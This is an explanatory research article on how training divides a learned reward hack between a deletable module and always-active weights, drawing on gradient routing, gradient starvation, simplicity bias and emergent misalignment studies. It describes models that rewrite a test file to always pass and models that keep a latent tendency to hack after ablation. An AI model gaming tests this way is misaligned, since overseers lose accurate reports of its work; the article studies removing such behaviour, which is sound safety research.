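# Which parameters learn a misbehaviour when several network components could each implement it

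## What does it mean for one part of a network to have learned a misbehaviour?

A neural network is a mathematical function with very many adjustable values, called parameters or weights. Training changes these values until the network's outputs score well on some measure of success. If the measure is flawed, training can produce a reward hack, which is behaviour that earns a high score but defeats the designers' intent. One proposed remedy is for developers to set aside a group of parameters to learn the hack, then delete that group before releasing the network. This helps only if the hack forms inside that group. Other parameters can often implement the same hack and earn the same score.

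### Training, adapters and a reward hack

Training consists of many small steps. In each step, the forward pass turns an input into an output, and a loss function measures how far the output is from a target. The backward pass then computes the gradient, which gives, for each parameter, how much the loss would change if that parameter moved slightly. In the standard update rule, each parameter's new value is its old value minus the gradient times the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of the step (Ren, 2025, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*).

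Developers who adapt a large model to a new task often freeze its existing weights and train an adapter, a small set of new parameters whose output is added to that of the existing layers. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) attach two adapters to every layer of a model. A block that computed MLP(x) for an input x then computes MLP(x) + g_R(x) + g_F(x), where g_R and g_F are the two adapters. In a model of eight billion parameters, the adapters together increase the parameter count by about 0.7 per cent. Both adapters initially output exactly zero, so the network starts out behaving as if they were absent.

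In reinforcement learning, the model generates attempts without being shown a correct output, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. Ward and colleagues use a coding game from earlier work by Khalifa and colleagues. One prompt gives the numbers 44, 19 and 35, the target 98, and two files: a solution file with a blank for an arithmetic expression, and a test file that checks the expression. The model returns both files and receives full reward if its solution passes the test it returned. An honest answer fills in 44 + 19 + 35. A hack gets the same reward by rewriting the test so that it always returns "true", whatever the expression. Under ordinary training on this reward, the model came to replace the test on most of its attempts.

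### Why behaviour does not fix location

Suppose a network has only two parameters, a and b. Its output is a + b, the target is 1, and an output of 1 represents the full hack. A component is any group of parameters that can change the output. Here, a represents the always-active weights, which are trainable parameters that take part in every forward pass and that the developers keep. The parameter b represents the designated module, which is the component the developers intend to delete. Deleting a component, usually by setting it to zero, is called an ablation, and the network without its module is called the deployment configuration.

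The loss is zero everywhere on the line a + b = 1, so training determines the sum of a and b but not how it is split between them. The split depends on where a and b started and how fast each moved.

| Always-active weights (a) | Module (b) | Whole network | Module deleted | Module alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| ½ | ½ | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| −1 | 2 | 1 | −1 | 2 |

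No test of the whole network can tell these rows apart. They differ only once somebody takes a part away.

The same ambiguity arises in real adapters. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common type, adds a correction to an existing weight matrix W. Ward and colleagues consider two such adapters in the limiting case where each correction can be any matrix. The layer then uses W + Δ₁ + Δ₂ and, as with a + b, the gradients for Δ₁ and Δ₂ are equal on every example, whatever values the two hold. Ward and colleagues found that LoRA adapters separated behaviours less well than adapters with their own hidden units, and they suspect that this ambiguity is the reason.

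Even with access to the weights, we cannot always tell which part of a network has learned a behaviour. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) exhaustively searched small networks for circuits (subsets of the network that account for its behaviour) and found several incompatible ones that reproduced the behaviour with no error.

Even when the loss leaves open how a behaviour is split between components, the training process can determine the split. Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026) analysed a simplified model in *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?* It had three attention heads, which are parallel units, each with identical access to every input feature. One task needed a certain feature and another needed to ignore it, so the best compromise gave the feature half weight. They proved that gradient descent from small random starting values concentrates the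 disputed feature in particular heads. Deleting those heads then improves one task and harms the other, even though training had already reached the best joint solution. The theorem is about a very small model.

Researchers use different names for the two roles. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) adds extra neurons to a language model and deletes them after training; those neurons are the designated module. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) calls the parameters it deletes "forget" parameters and those it keeps "retain" parameters. Ward and colleagues use the same two words for their adapters. *Memorization Sinks* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2025), which studies word-for-word memorisation, calls the module's neurons "sink neurons" and the always-active weights "shared neurons". *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026)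 calls the adapter it discards the "inoculation adapter" and the one it deploys the "task adapter".

The experiments do not fit this description exactly. Riché and colleagues train the inoculation adapter first and then freeze it, so it learns nothing while the task adapter trains. Ghosal and colleagues switch on a different subset of sink neurons for each text. In Ward and colleagues' experiments, the frozen base model also runs on every input, but it does not count among the always-active weights because it cannot learn.

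### What a single update consists of

If the loss is half the squared error, the gradient for any parameter is a product of two factors. One is the residual, the output minus the target. The other is the parameter's influence, the amount by which the output changes when the parameter moves. Adding up over a batch of examples, and sorting the examples by kind, gives the following decomposition:

**update to a component from one kind of example = how often the example occurs × residual × the component's influence on the output × gradient mask × learning rate**

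Each step moves the parameters in the direction that reduces the error. In the two-parameter network, suppose a and b both start at zero, a tenth of the examples have the target 1, and the learning rate is 0.1. For those examples, the residual has size 1 and each parameter has influence 1. In an average step, they move each parameter by 0.1 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 0.1, or 0.01.

The mask multiplies the gradient. It equals 1 in ordinary training, and gradient routing sets it to other values, often 0, for chosen examples and parameters. As Cloud and colleagues define it, the mask acts only in the backward pass, so a component with a mask of 0 still contributes to the output, and therefore to the residual that every other component receives.

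Real networks replace the single numbers with vectors and matrices. For a classifier with the usual cross-entropy loss, Ren shows that the residual is the vector of predicted probabilities minus a vector with a 1 at the correct answer. Direction then matters as well as size, because two examples of the same hack can push a weight in opposite directions and average close to zero even when each push is large. The decomposition therefore multiplies the residual by the influence for each example and then averages the products. Multiplying the average residual by the average influence can give a different answer.

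Reinforcement learning adds another factor to the update, called the advantage. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method, the model makes several attempts at each prompt. An attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) shows that, with a single update per batch, the gradient is the advantage times the gradient of the attempt's log-probability, plus a term that keeps the model near a reference version. *Decomposing the Entropy-Performance Exchange* (2025) derives the update for the network's last weight matrix as an advantage term, times the difference between the sampled word-piece and the model's probabilities, times the activity of the layer below. The advantage replaces the target in determining whether and how strongly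 to reinforce an attempt. The difference between the sampled word-piece and the model's probabilities is similar to a residual, and it shrinks as the model becomes more certain of what it will write.

The advantage of a hack depends on the rewards of the other attempts in its group. Ward and colleagues sample sixteen attempts per prompt with their eight-billion-parameter model. If one hack earns a reward of 1 and the other fifteen attempts earn nothing, the hack's advantage is nearly 4. The advantage drops to about 1 if eight of the sixteen earn the reward, by honest work or by hacking, and to zero if all sixteen do. The first factor also changes, because the model's own behaviour now determines how often the hack occurs.

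For plain gradient steps, the decomposition describes the change in the parameters exactly. Ren's account of the resulting change in the network's output is a first-order approximation, with an error that grows with the square of the learning rate. Under adaptive optimisers, even the decomposition of the parameter change is no longer exact. Adam, for example, divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of the size of its gradients, so a component whose gradients are uniformly ten times smaller still takes steps of nearly the same size. Adam would therefore have cancelled the change in overall scale that Ward and colleagues' masks produced, so they computed the running estimate from the unmasked gradients. Under Adam, the decomposition still indicates fairly well which examples dominate the update of a given parameter, but it indicates poorly which of two components moves further.

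### How researchers locate a behaviour

The most direct test is to ablate the module and measure how much of the misbehaviour remains. In the coding game, the model that Ward and colleagues trained with gradient routing replaced the test on up to 38 per cent of attempts when both adapters were running. Deleting the forget adapter reduced hacks of all types to 1.6 per cent, below the model's 4.7 per cent before reinforcement learning. Deletion alone does not explain the drop, because in a control run where every attempt updated both adapters, deleting one of them left hacks on roughly 22 per cent of attempts.

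The complementary test runs the network with the module and without the always-active adapter. Ward and colleagues used it as a diagnostic and found that, by the end of training, the hacking was entirely in the forget adapter. Each test covers a gap in the other. Suppose the output cannot exceed 1 and a and b both equal 1. Deleting the module changes nothing, yet the module alone produces the full hack, because the network holds two copies of it. Now suppose the output is a × b, again with both equal to 1. Deletion removes the hack, which looks like success, but the module alone produces nothing because the hack needs both parts.

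Language models can contain more than one route to the same output. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) tested two-step riddles, such as one about *The Lion King* with Simba as the intermediate step and Scar as the answer. Overwriting twelve selected neurons with their values from the simpler question made three small models prefer the intermediate answer on 28 riddles. Yavuz then measured all 4,096 subsets of each group of twelve. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common were each enough to flip the preference. The riddles involve facts the models already held rather than hacks they had learned, but the same limit applies to ablating a hack, because finding one set of neurons that controls a behaviour does not rule out another.

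The replacement value also affects the result. In a separate experiment on capital cities, Yavuz set twelve neurons to zero, and the model's margin in favour of the right answer fell by 27 per cent. Replacing the same neurons with their values from other questions had almost no effect. The answer depended on a nearly constant signal from these neurons, which showed no sign of storing information about any particular city. Zero is a less arbitrary replacement for an adapter that began with zero output than for a neuron in the original network, though the other weights may have come to rely on the adapter too by the end of training.

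Ablation can also understate what a component did. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) found one or two neurons in each of four language models that carried just over half of the model's verdict on whether a statement was true. When they weakened the signal from these neurons by measured amounts, they found that 52 of the 81 downstream units they observed opposed the signal in proportion to its strength, even in the intact model. In the two-parameter network, suppose b is 2 and a always equals minus half of b, so the output is 1. Deleting b lowers the output by only 1, although b had contributed 2, because a's contribution of minus 1 disappears too.

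The result of deleting a component also depends on the prompts used to test the model afterwards. Ward and colleagues fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on recorded coding sessions, half of which contained hacks. In the version trained without gradient routing, the model hacked on fewer than about 5 per cent of held-out tasks after one adapter was deleted, which looks like successful removal. When explicitly prompted to hack, however, it did so on roughly 80 per cent of tasks, compared with about 30 per cent for the model before fine-tuning. Each figure comes from a single training run and 99 tasks, but the gap is large enough to take seriously. The always-active weights had kept a tendency to hack that ordinary prompts did not bring out.

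Researchers have added stricter checks when the aim is to remove knowledge. Loss on the deleted subject can look high merely because the network gives the relevant words extremely low probabilities, so Shilov and colleagues fit a simple correction to the output before they measure the loss. They also retrain the ablated network on the deleted subject and count the steps it takes to recover. Their model needed 350 steps to relearn biology, as many as a model that had never seen the articles labelled as biology or related subjects, while a model that had undergone a standard unlearning procedure after training needed 50. Cloud and colleagues trained a new decoder on one half of a network's internal encoding of digit images to see which digits it could reconstruct from that half alone.

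Gradient norms are another kind of evidence. They measure how strongly an example would change each component. Shilov and colleagues divide the size of the gradient by the size of the parameters to compare small and large components. In a model trained on English and Spanish stories, where Spanish was the language to remove, Spanish text mostly updated the forget parameters. The retain parameters received updates of similar size from both languages, although other tests showed that they had learned very little Spanish. Shilov and colleagues conclude that the size of a gradient is not enough evidence and that its direction probably matters. Ward and colleagues did not find a strong separation between their adapters by this measure in exploratory reinforcement learning experiments.

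Gradient norms may be of little use for locating a hack, as the two-parameter network shows. The gradients for a and b are equal at every step of training, and both are zero at the end, whether the hack is in the always-active weights, in the module, or half in each.

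## Why does the first solution learned stop others from being learned?

In the two-parameter network, a and b both stop changing once their sum reaches the target, because every gradient has the residual as a factor and the residual is then zero. Similarly, when several solutions would fit the same training examples in a large network, the solution that grows first reduces the error on those examples, which leaves a smaller gradient for learning the others. Researchers call this loss of learning signal gradient starvation. Simplicity bias is a related tendency of gradient training to find simple solutions first and often stop there.

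Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers and small artificial tasks, where the rival solutions use different features of the input, such as a digit's colour and its shape. Only part of the theory applies when the rival solutions use different groups of parameters.

### How a fitted example loses its gradient

A two-class classifier can sort inputs into classes labelled +1 and −1 by the sign of its output. The margin m is the output multiplied by the correct label, so it is positive when the answer is right and grows as the network becomes more confident in that answer. The usual loss for this task, logistic loss, is log(1 + e^−m). Differentiating it shows that each parameter's gradient from an example contains the factor 1/(1 + e^m). This factor is the size of the residual, and it equals the probability that the network still assigns to the wrong class. It is 0.5 at m = 0, 0.12 at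 m = 2 and 0.018 at m = 4. Other things being equal, an example with a margin of 4 moves a parameter about one twenty-eighth as far as an example with a margin of 0.

Now suppose that two features each predict the label perfectly. Feature 1 has size 3 and feature 2 has size 1, and the network multiplies each by its own weight, so the margin is m = 3w₁ + w₂. Both weights start at zero. At every step w₁ moves three times as far as w₂ because feature 1 is three times as large, and each unit of w₁ also adds three times as much to the margin. Feature 1 therefore contributes nine times as much to the margin as feature 2. When the margin reaches 4, 3.6 of it comes from feature 1 and 0.4 from feature 2.

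Without feature 1, feature 2 would have reached a margin of about 1.6 in the same training time. On an input containing only feature 2, the network would then have given the right label a probability of 0.84, compared with 0.60 when feature 1 is present during training. The second weight keeps growing, because the factor 1/(1 + e^m) never reaches zero, but its growth becomes extremely slow.

### Frequent features and strong features

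The term comes from Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*. They considered a class in which every example contains one feature and only a fraction λ also contain a second. Neither feature occurs in the other class, so either one identifies the class. Under strong assumptions, including that the two classes activate separate neurons when training begins, they proved that the rare feature contributes at most λ times as much to the margin as the common one. If the rare feature occurs in a tenth of the class's examples, and training continues until the network is 99.99 per cent confident about the common feature, its confidence on an input with only the rare feature is at most 72 per cent.

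Part of this gap comes from rarity alone, since a feature that occurs in a tenth of the examples receives a tenth of the updates. Starvation widens the gap because those updates are also small. Each comes from an example that the network can already classify using the common feature.

Tachet des Combes and colleagues brightened every dog picture and darkened every cat picture in an image collection. A network trained on the altered pictures classified altered test pictures perfectly, but it was right on only 43.2 per cent of the originals, slightly worse than guessing. They concluded that the most frequent feature had kept the network from learning the others. But brightness is also a much simpler feature than the shape of a cat, so the experiment does not separate the effect of frequency from that of simplicity.

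A very small change in the data can cause one solution to stop another from being learned. In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki and colleagues (2020) trained a network with 500 hidden units on two classes of points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the classes, the network used both coordinates and learned a curved boundary. When the points were shifted slightly so that a straight line could just separate them, the network learned to use only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, several standard regularisers and a different optimiser did not restore the curved boundary.

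Pezeshki and colleagues' main theorem concerns the strength of features rather than their frequency. It assumes that the network is so wide that its output is nearly a linear function of its parameters, and that it is trained to separate two classes with logistic loss and weight decay, a penalty on large weights. To define features, they collect the gradients of the output on all training examples into a matrix, multiply each row by the correct label, and split the result into independent directions by singular value decomposition. Each direction is a feature, and its singular value is its strength.

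The theorem is about two features that overlap slightly, meaning that some of the same examples contribute to both. If feature 1 is the stronger, the trained network's response to feature 2 falls as feature 1's strength increases, even though feature 2 is unchanged. If each feature belonged to a single example of its own, neither would affect the other.

From this analysis they derived a remedy, spectral decoupling, which replaces weight decay with a penalty on the square of the network's output. The penalty limits how much margin the strong feature can build up, which leaves some gradient for the weak one. They tested it on handwritten digits whose colour matched the label in 80 to 90 per cent of training images but only 10 per cent of test images. Test accuracy was 23.7 per cent with ordinary training, 68.4 per cent with spectral decoupling, and 73.0 per cent for a network trained on grey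 images, which had no colour to exploit. Spectral decoupling allowed the network to learn shape but did not stop it from learning colour. When the images contained colour but no digit, the networks trained with and without spectral decoupling both scored 9.4 per cent, as they would if both had learned the colour rule.

These figures are somewhat inflated, because the researchers used the test conditions to choose the settings for every method. They also tested spectral decoupling on classifying hair colour in CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which very few of the men are blond. Accuracy on the worst-served group rose from 40 to 83 per cent. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) later repeated the comparison after tuning the learning rate and weight decay of both methods. The benefit was then much smaller,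 with ordinary training reaching 72.8 per cent and spectral decoupling 81.4 per cent.

Researchers in this field mostly regard starvation as a fault, but it could help a developer who wants to confine a reward hack to one module. Once that module produces the hack, the always-active weights receive little gradient from which to learn a second copy. By the same reasoning, a penalty like spectral decoupling could make a second copy more likely, though this is an inference from the theory, not an experimental result.

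### Why simple features tend to come first

Starvation requires one solution to get ahead of the others, and a solution often gets ahead because it is simpler. To test this, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) needed a definition of simplicity that did not depend on what networks learn. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, they measured a feature's simplicity by counting the straight pieces in the simplest boundary that classifies as accurately as the feature allows. A "linear" feature needs only one piece, a single threshold. In a "five-slab" feature, the two classes occupy five alternating bands, so separating them takes four pieces.

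They then built datasets in which one simple feature and many complex ones each predicted the label perfectly. To find out which features a trained network used, they shuffled a feature's values across the test examples, which broke its connection with the label. Shuffling the simple feature reduced accuracy to chance, while shuffling all the complex features changed neither the accuracy nor the confidence of the predictions. This held even with 249 complex features. The networks could learn the complex features, because they reached 100 per cent accuracy when the researchers removed the simple one.

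The same thing happened with images. Each picture had a handwritten zero or one in its top half and a car or truck in its bottom half, and the two halves always agreed. Four standard image networks classified the pictures perfectly from the digit alone. One of them, GoogLeNet, reached 95.4 per cent accuracy when trained to tell cars from trucks without any digits.

In another dataset, the networks relied on the simple feature even though it could give at most 95 per cent accuracy and every complex feature could give 100 per cent. They got about 95 per cent of test examples right. Starvation alone does not explain this well, because the examples that the simple feature gets wrong should keep a large residual and so continue to push the network towards a complex feature. But accuracy on the training data was between 98 and 99.9 per cent, so the networks had also fitted most of the examples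 that the simple feature gets wrong, apparently in a way that did not work on new data.

Puli and colleagues showed how this can happen in a linear classifier. One input always matched the label. Another, a shortcut, matched it in only 90 per cent of training examples but was ten times as large. The other 298 inputs were random noise. After 50,000 passes through 1,000 examples, the training loss was about a billionth, but accuracy was below 40 per cent on test data in which the shortcut's relationship with the label was reversed. The classifier had used the shortcut for most training examples and memorised the noise in the rest.

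Their explanation is that training with logistic loss drives a linear classifier towards the solution that achieves a given margin with the smallest weights. A large shortcut plus some memorised noise can need smaller weights than the reliable input does. They also showed that their example violates an assumption in the analysis by Pezeshki and colleagues, although spectral decoupling still works on it. Longer training should help if starvation only slows the second solution, but it will not remove a shortcut that belongs to the solution training is approaching. Both effects probably occur, and we cannot tell from a low loss which one kept the second solution out.

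### Learned but unused features

A network may still have learned a feature that its predictions do not depend on. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained networks on the two-part images, then fitted a new final layer to images in which digit and label were unrelated. When the digit had matched the label in 99 or 95 per cent of training images, they could recover the complex feature from the network's internal activity almost as accurately as from a network trained on that feature alone. When the match had been perfect, this still worked if the bottom half showed a second digit or an item of clothing, but it worked less well with cars and trucks.

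Their clearest example used photographs of birds. In training, waterbirds always appeared against water and landbirds against land. Accuracy in the worst group was 38.4 per cent on mismatched test images, but the same network reached 94 per cent against a plain grey background. It had started from weights trained on a large general image collection, so it may already have had useful bird features before this training. This raises a concern about deleting a module, because the always-active weights could likewise hold most of what a hack requires while having little effect on the output, as with the model that seldom hacked after Ward and colleagues deleted an adapter but did so readily when prompted.

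Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, found that a simpler competing feature delayed the learning of a complex one but didn't prevent it. Even when the simple feature agreed with the label 99 per cent of the time, a network that received a constant supply of new examples eventually learned the complex feature perfectly. The neurons divided into two groups, one with large weights on the inputs for the simple feature and the other with large weights on the inputs for the complex one. The first group kept the simple feature after the second had learned the complex one. This suggests that a better solution learned later in one set of parameters need not erase an earlier one in another.

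The optimiser also matters. Most of this older work used plain gradient descent, but language-model training normally uses Adam or a close relative. Adam largely cancels differences in gradient size between parameters. If w₁ and w₂ in the earlier example took equal steps, feature 2 would supply 1.0 of a margin of 4, compared with 0.4 under plain gradient descent.

Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Rich and the Simple*, proved for small networks that plain gradient descent learns a straight boundary using one input, while a simplified form of Adam learns a bent boundary using both. They also trained networks on the digit-and-vehicle images, with the digit matching the label 95 per cent of the time. Accuracy on the worst combination of digit and vehicle was 0.8 per cent with plain stochastic gradient descent and 14.2 per cent with Adam. After they refitted the final layer, it rose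 to 71.0 and 84.7 per cent. Adam weakened the bias in this test but left the networks far from reliable. Shah and colleagues had found extreme simplicity bias under several optimisers, but in their image test the digit always matched the label.

### General and narrow misalignment in language models

Large language models show a similar preference between broad and narrow behaviours. A model trained on a narrow type of bad output, such as insecure code, may also start giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. The model could fit the training data in at least two ways, by learning to write insecure code or by learning to behave badly in general.

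Soligo, Turner and colleagues compared the two solutions and found the general one much easier to reach, judged by measures of efficiency and stability, according to the summary in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026). *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes the argument in the same way, and notes the group's earlier finding that models trained on different narrow datasets converged on nearly the same direction in their internal activity.

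Gradient starvation plausibly explains why training does not go on to find the narrow solution. If every training example is a bad answer on one subject, a model that answers badly on every subject fits them all. Once the model has learned to do this, little error remains to train it to limit bad answers to that one subject, because no example penalises bad answers on other subjects.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* reports training one model on one subject, risky financial advice, with 29 schedules for varying the learning rate. No schedule produced better behaviour on other subjects at a similar or lower training loss. This agrees with the claim that the narrow solution is hard to find, although varying the learning rate is a limited way of searching for it.

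The general solution may be easy to learn because much of it exists before fine-tuning. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identified a small set of directions in the original model's activity shared by four unrelated kinds of bad training data. Removing those directions throughout fine-tuning lowered the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7 per cent to zero. Adding them to the original model, without fine-tuning, raised the rate to as much as 45.4 per cent. If the model already has a representation of bad behaviour that strongly influences its output, small weight changes are enough to amplify it, and they can fit the training data before a more specific rule develops.

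Broad misalignment does not always occur, and its breadth varies. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) identifies training data that caused broad misalignment only when the fine-tuning method had limited capacity. This is compatible with the explanation that training favours the easier solution, because a restricted adapter may have less room for a rule with exceptions. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples at first seemed to reverse the misalignment almost immediately, but differences in response length explained most of the effect. Results about which solution is "easier" could be sensitive to similar details.

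The ease of a reward hack may also depend on how readily the model can produce the text it requires. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers trained models against judges with built-in biases that the models could exploit. Once hacking began, its rate rose by at least 40 per cent within 100 steps in every run but one. In that run the hack required a strict format, and the researchers suggest that such text was hard for their small model to generate.

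### From competing features to competing components

Starvation can affect one group of parameters more than another. *Beyond the Aggregation Dilemma* (2026) describes a model that processes different kinds of data, including images, through separate groups of parameters called projectors. When all the projectors shared one loss, the most informative kind of data quickly reduced the error, and the gradient reaching the weaker image projector faded early. Adding a training objective designed to isolate the gradients kept the projectors learning.

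The difference in the data those projectors received determined which one fell behind. An adapter and the always-active weights beside it, however, usually receive the same input and can implement the same hack. Suppose that a is 0.9 and b is 0 in the two-parameter network. The residual has fallen to 0.1, so the gradients for a and b are both a tenth of what they were at the start. They would be the same if a were 0 and b were 0.9. Because a small residual weakens learning in every component, it explains why the component that is behind stops catching up, but not how the other got ahead.

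Under the 2020 theorem's definition of a feature, the parameters a and b merge into a single feature, their sum, because they have identical effects on every example. Their difference, a − b, is a direction of zero strength, and gradient descent with equal learning rates and no masks or weight decay never changes it, however large the residual is. The theorem therefore describes how the whole network acquires the hack, but not how the two components divide it.

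A lead is not necessarily permanent. Among pairs that satisfy a + b = 1, a = b = ½ has the smallest sum of squares, so weight decay slowly pulls the network towards an equal split. If b had learned the whole hack, a long enough run with weight decay would move half of it into a while hardly changing the network's output. Real components are not linear or interchangeable in this way, so the calculation shows only that such a drift is possible.

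Starvation also happens separately for each example. A module that produces the hack on some prompts removes the residual only on those prompts. If the module produces hacks that rewrite a test file but not hacks that exploit a weakness in the scoring program, the always-active weights still receive a full gradient from the second kind and can learn it.

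## What makes one component learn faster than another?

A small residual keeps the component that is behind from catching up. Which component gets ahead depends on the components' learning rates, starting weights and numbers of layers, and on how many of the training inputs each one acts on. The mathematics for all four factors comes from networks much simpler than a language model. The closest experimental evidence comes from networks that process two kinds of input in separate branches.

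### Additive and multiplicative growth

Suppose both parameters in the two-parameter network start at zero and *a* has twice the learning rate of *b*. Their gradients are equal, so *a* moves twice as far. When the sum reaches 1, *a* holds two-thirds of the hack and *b* holds one-third, the same ratio as their learning rates.

Real components have several layers, whose weights are multiplied together. Suppose that a is the product of two weights, u₁ and u₂, and b is the product of two others. Changing u₁ changes the output in proportion to u₂, so the gradient for u₁ contains u₂ as a factor, and vice versa. Both gradients are tiny while both weights are tiny, and as each weight grows, the other changes faster. If the two weights start equal and the steps are small, a changes at the rate 2 × learning rate × residual × a, so it grows exponentially while the residual is roughly constant.

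Now let a and b both start at 0.0001, with a's learning rate again twice b's. Whenever b has grown by some factor, a has grown by the square of that factor. By the time their sum reaches 1, b has grown about a hundredfold and a nearly ten-thousandfold. This leaves b with about 1 per cent of the hack, compared with a third when growth was additive.

A head start has a milder effect. With equal learning rates, both products grow by the same factor, so if a starts ten times as large as b, the ratio is still 10:1 at the end. If each component is instead a product of three weights, growth is faster than exponential and the ratio increases in favour of the larger component.

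| Each component | Advantage of a | Final share of a | Final share of b |
|---|---|---|---|
| One weight, starting at 0 | Twice the learning rate | 67% | 33% |
| Product of two weights, starting at 0.0001 | Twice the learning rate | 99% | 1% |
| Product of two weights, starting at 0.1 | Twice the learning rate | 73% | 27% |
| Product of two weights | Starts at 0.001, b at 0.0001 | 91% | 9% |
| Product of three weights | Starts at 0.001, b at 0.0001 | 99.95% | 0.05% |

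The third row differs from the second only in the size of the starting values. A component that starts at 0.1 needs to grow less than tenfold, so the faster component has little time to compound its advantage.

These figures are for plain gradient descent. Under an idealised version of Adam, whose steps do not depend on the size of the gradient, the advantage in the second row would leave b with 20 per cent instead of 1, and the tenfold head start in the fourth row would produce a final split of only 52 to 48. The theories described below also assume plain gradient descent, so they probably overstate how uneven the split would be under Adam.

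### Depth and starting weights

*Learning dynamics of deep linear networks with multiple pathways* (Shi, Shea-Brown and Buice, 2022) works out the general case for networks with parallel pathways, each a chain of weight matrices, whose outputs are added together. The task was to map eight items to fifteen properties, which can be split mathematically into independent patterns that the network learns separately. With two matrices in each pathway, the two pathways shared each pattern more or less evenly. The sharing was already uneven with three or four matrices, and with seven, each of the strongest patterns was almost entirely in one pathway. Networks with either of two common nonlinear activation functions behaved the same way.

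The two pathways had the same design and learning rate and differed only in their random starting weights. Depth amplified that difference. With other random seeds, the patterns ended up in different pathways. In the limit of infinitely wide layers, the random differences disappear, and the theory predicts equal shares at any depth.

If hacks behave like these patterns, either of two equally suitable components could learn a hack by chance. The module could also learn one hack and the always-active weights another, because under the theory, patterns need not all be learned by the same pathway.

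Pathways of different depths grow at different speeds even when their weights start at the same scale. *Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Restores Symmetry in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) compares a three-layer pathway with a seven-layer one. The shorter pathway receives larger gradients and grows exponentially faster, so with small steps it learns nearly the whole task. With very large steps, training is stable only at solutions where the loss curves gently, and these spread the task over both pathways. The shorter pathway still keeps the larger share, but the longer one regains part of the share it had lost.

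A component's learning speed also depends on the balance of its weights. *A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation* (Jarvis, Lee and colleagues, 2025) analyses a network with two hidden neurons, each forming its own pathway. It defines a neuron's imbalance as the square of its output weight minus the summed squares of its input weights. Gradient descent with small steps leaves this quantity unchanged throughout training, and a larger imbalance makes the neuron learn faster. The larger the faster neuron's imbalance relative to the slower one's, the more likely it is to finish learning before the slower one starts. As the faster neuron learns, it reduces the remaining error, which delays the slower neuron's start further.

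LoRA corrects a weight matrix by adding a product BA. Training normally starts with B at zero and A at random values, as *R-LoRA* (2025) describes. Ward and colleagues train similar adapters, with random input weights and output weights of zero. In both cases, the weights are not all tiny at the start, and the output weights receive a substantial gradient from the first step.

To apply this starting point to the two-component example, let each component be the product of an input weight that starts at 1 and an output weight that starts at 0, and let component a have twice the learning rate of the other. The final shares are then 70 and 30 per cent, close to the additive result. If the target were 10 instead of 1, the weights would have to change much more, and the shares would be 86 and 14 per cent. This suggests that a hack is more likely to be split between two new adapters than learned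 by only one, at least when fine-tuning needs only small changes. Consistent with this, deleting one adapter did not remove the hacking in the control run where Ward and colleagues updated both adapters on every attempt. That result does not test the calculation, because the frequency of a behaviour need not be proportional to the size of the component that produces it.

### The neural race reduction

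In these examples, every component acts on every input. *The Neural Race Reduction* (Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen, 2022) analyses gated deep linear networks, in which different components act on different inputs. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix, and switches called gates, which the researchers set in advance, turn particular units or connections on or off for each example. With suitable gates, the network can compute functions that an ordinary linear network cannot, yet its learning equations remain simple enough to analyse.

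Many standard networks have something similar to these gates. They use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass positive values through and replace negative ones with zero, so each unit is on for some inputs and off for others. On a small task that no linear network can solve, the learning curve that Saxe and colleagues calculated for a gated network closely matched that of a normally trained ReLU network.

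A path is a route through the network from an input to an output. The gradient for a weight matrix is a sum with one term for each path that uses the matrix. Each term multiplies the error at the end of that path by the other weights along it. So a path learns faster if its inputs and outputs are more strongly correlated, and a matrix learns faster if more paths run through it.

Saxe and colleagues illustrated this with a routing task. The network had M banks of inputs and M banks of outputs, and each example used one input bank and one output bank. Every input bank had its own first-layer matrix and every output bank its own last-layer matrix, but all examples passed through the same middle matrix. If the examples are spread evenly across the banks, each first-layer matrix is active on one example in M, while the middle matrix is active on all. When the weights are equal, the middle matrix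 therefore learns M times as fast as each first-layer matrix.

The middle matrix ends up less than M times as strong as an outer one because the layers multiply, so as the middle matrix grows, it also increases the gradients of the matrices before and after it. Let B₁ be the strength of an outer matrix and B₂ the strength of the middle one. Dividing one learning equation by the other gives B₂ × (change in B₂) = M × B₁ × (change in B₁), so B₂² − M × B₁² stays constant. If both strengths start near zero, B₂ must end at about √M times B₁. For the seven banks in the simulation, this is a factor of about 2.6, and the simulated networks agreed well with the prediction.

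The network could also reach zero training error on this task by using a separate middle pathway for each combination of input and output bank. With ten banks on each side there are 100 combinations, so each separate pathway learns from one example in 100, whereas a fully shared one learns from all of them. The equations that Saxe and colleagues derived imply that the shared middle layer learns 100 times as fast and the outer layers ten times as fast. When both solutions can develop in one network, they compete to remove the same error, which is the race in the paper's title. The shared solution removes it before the separate pathways have grown much.

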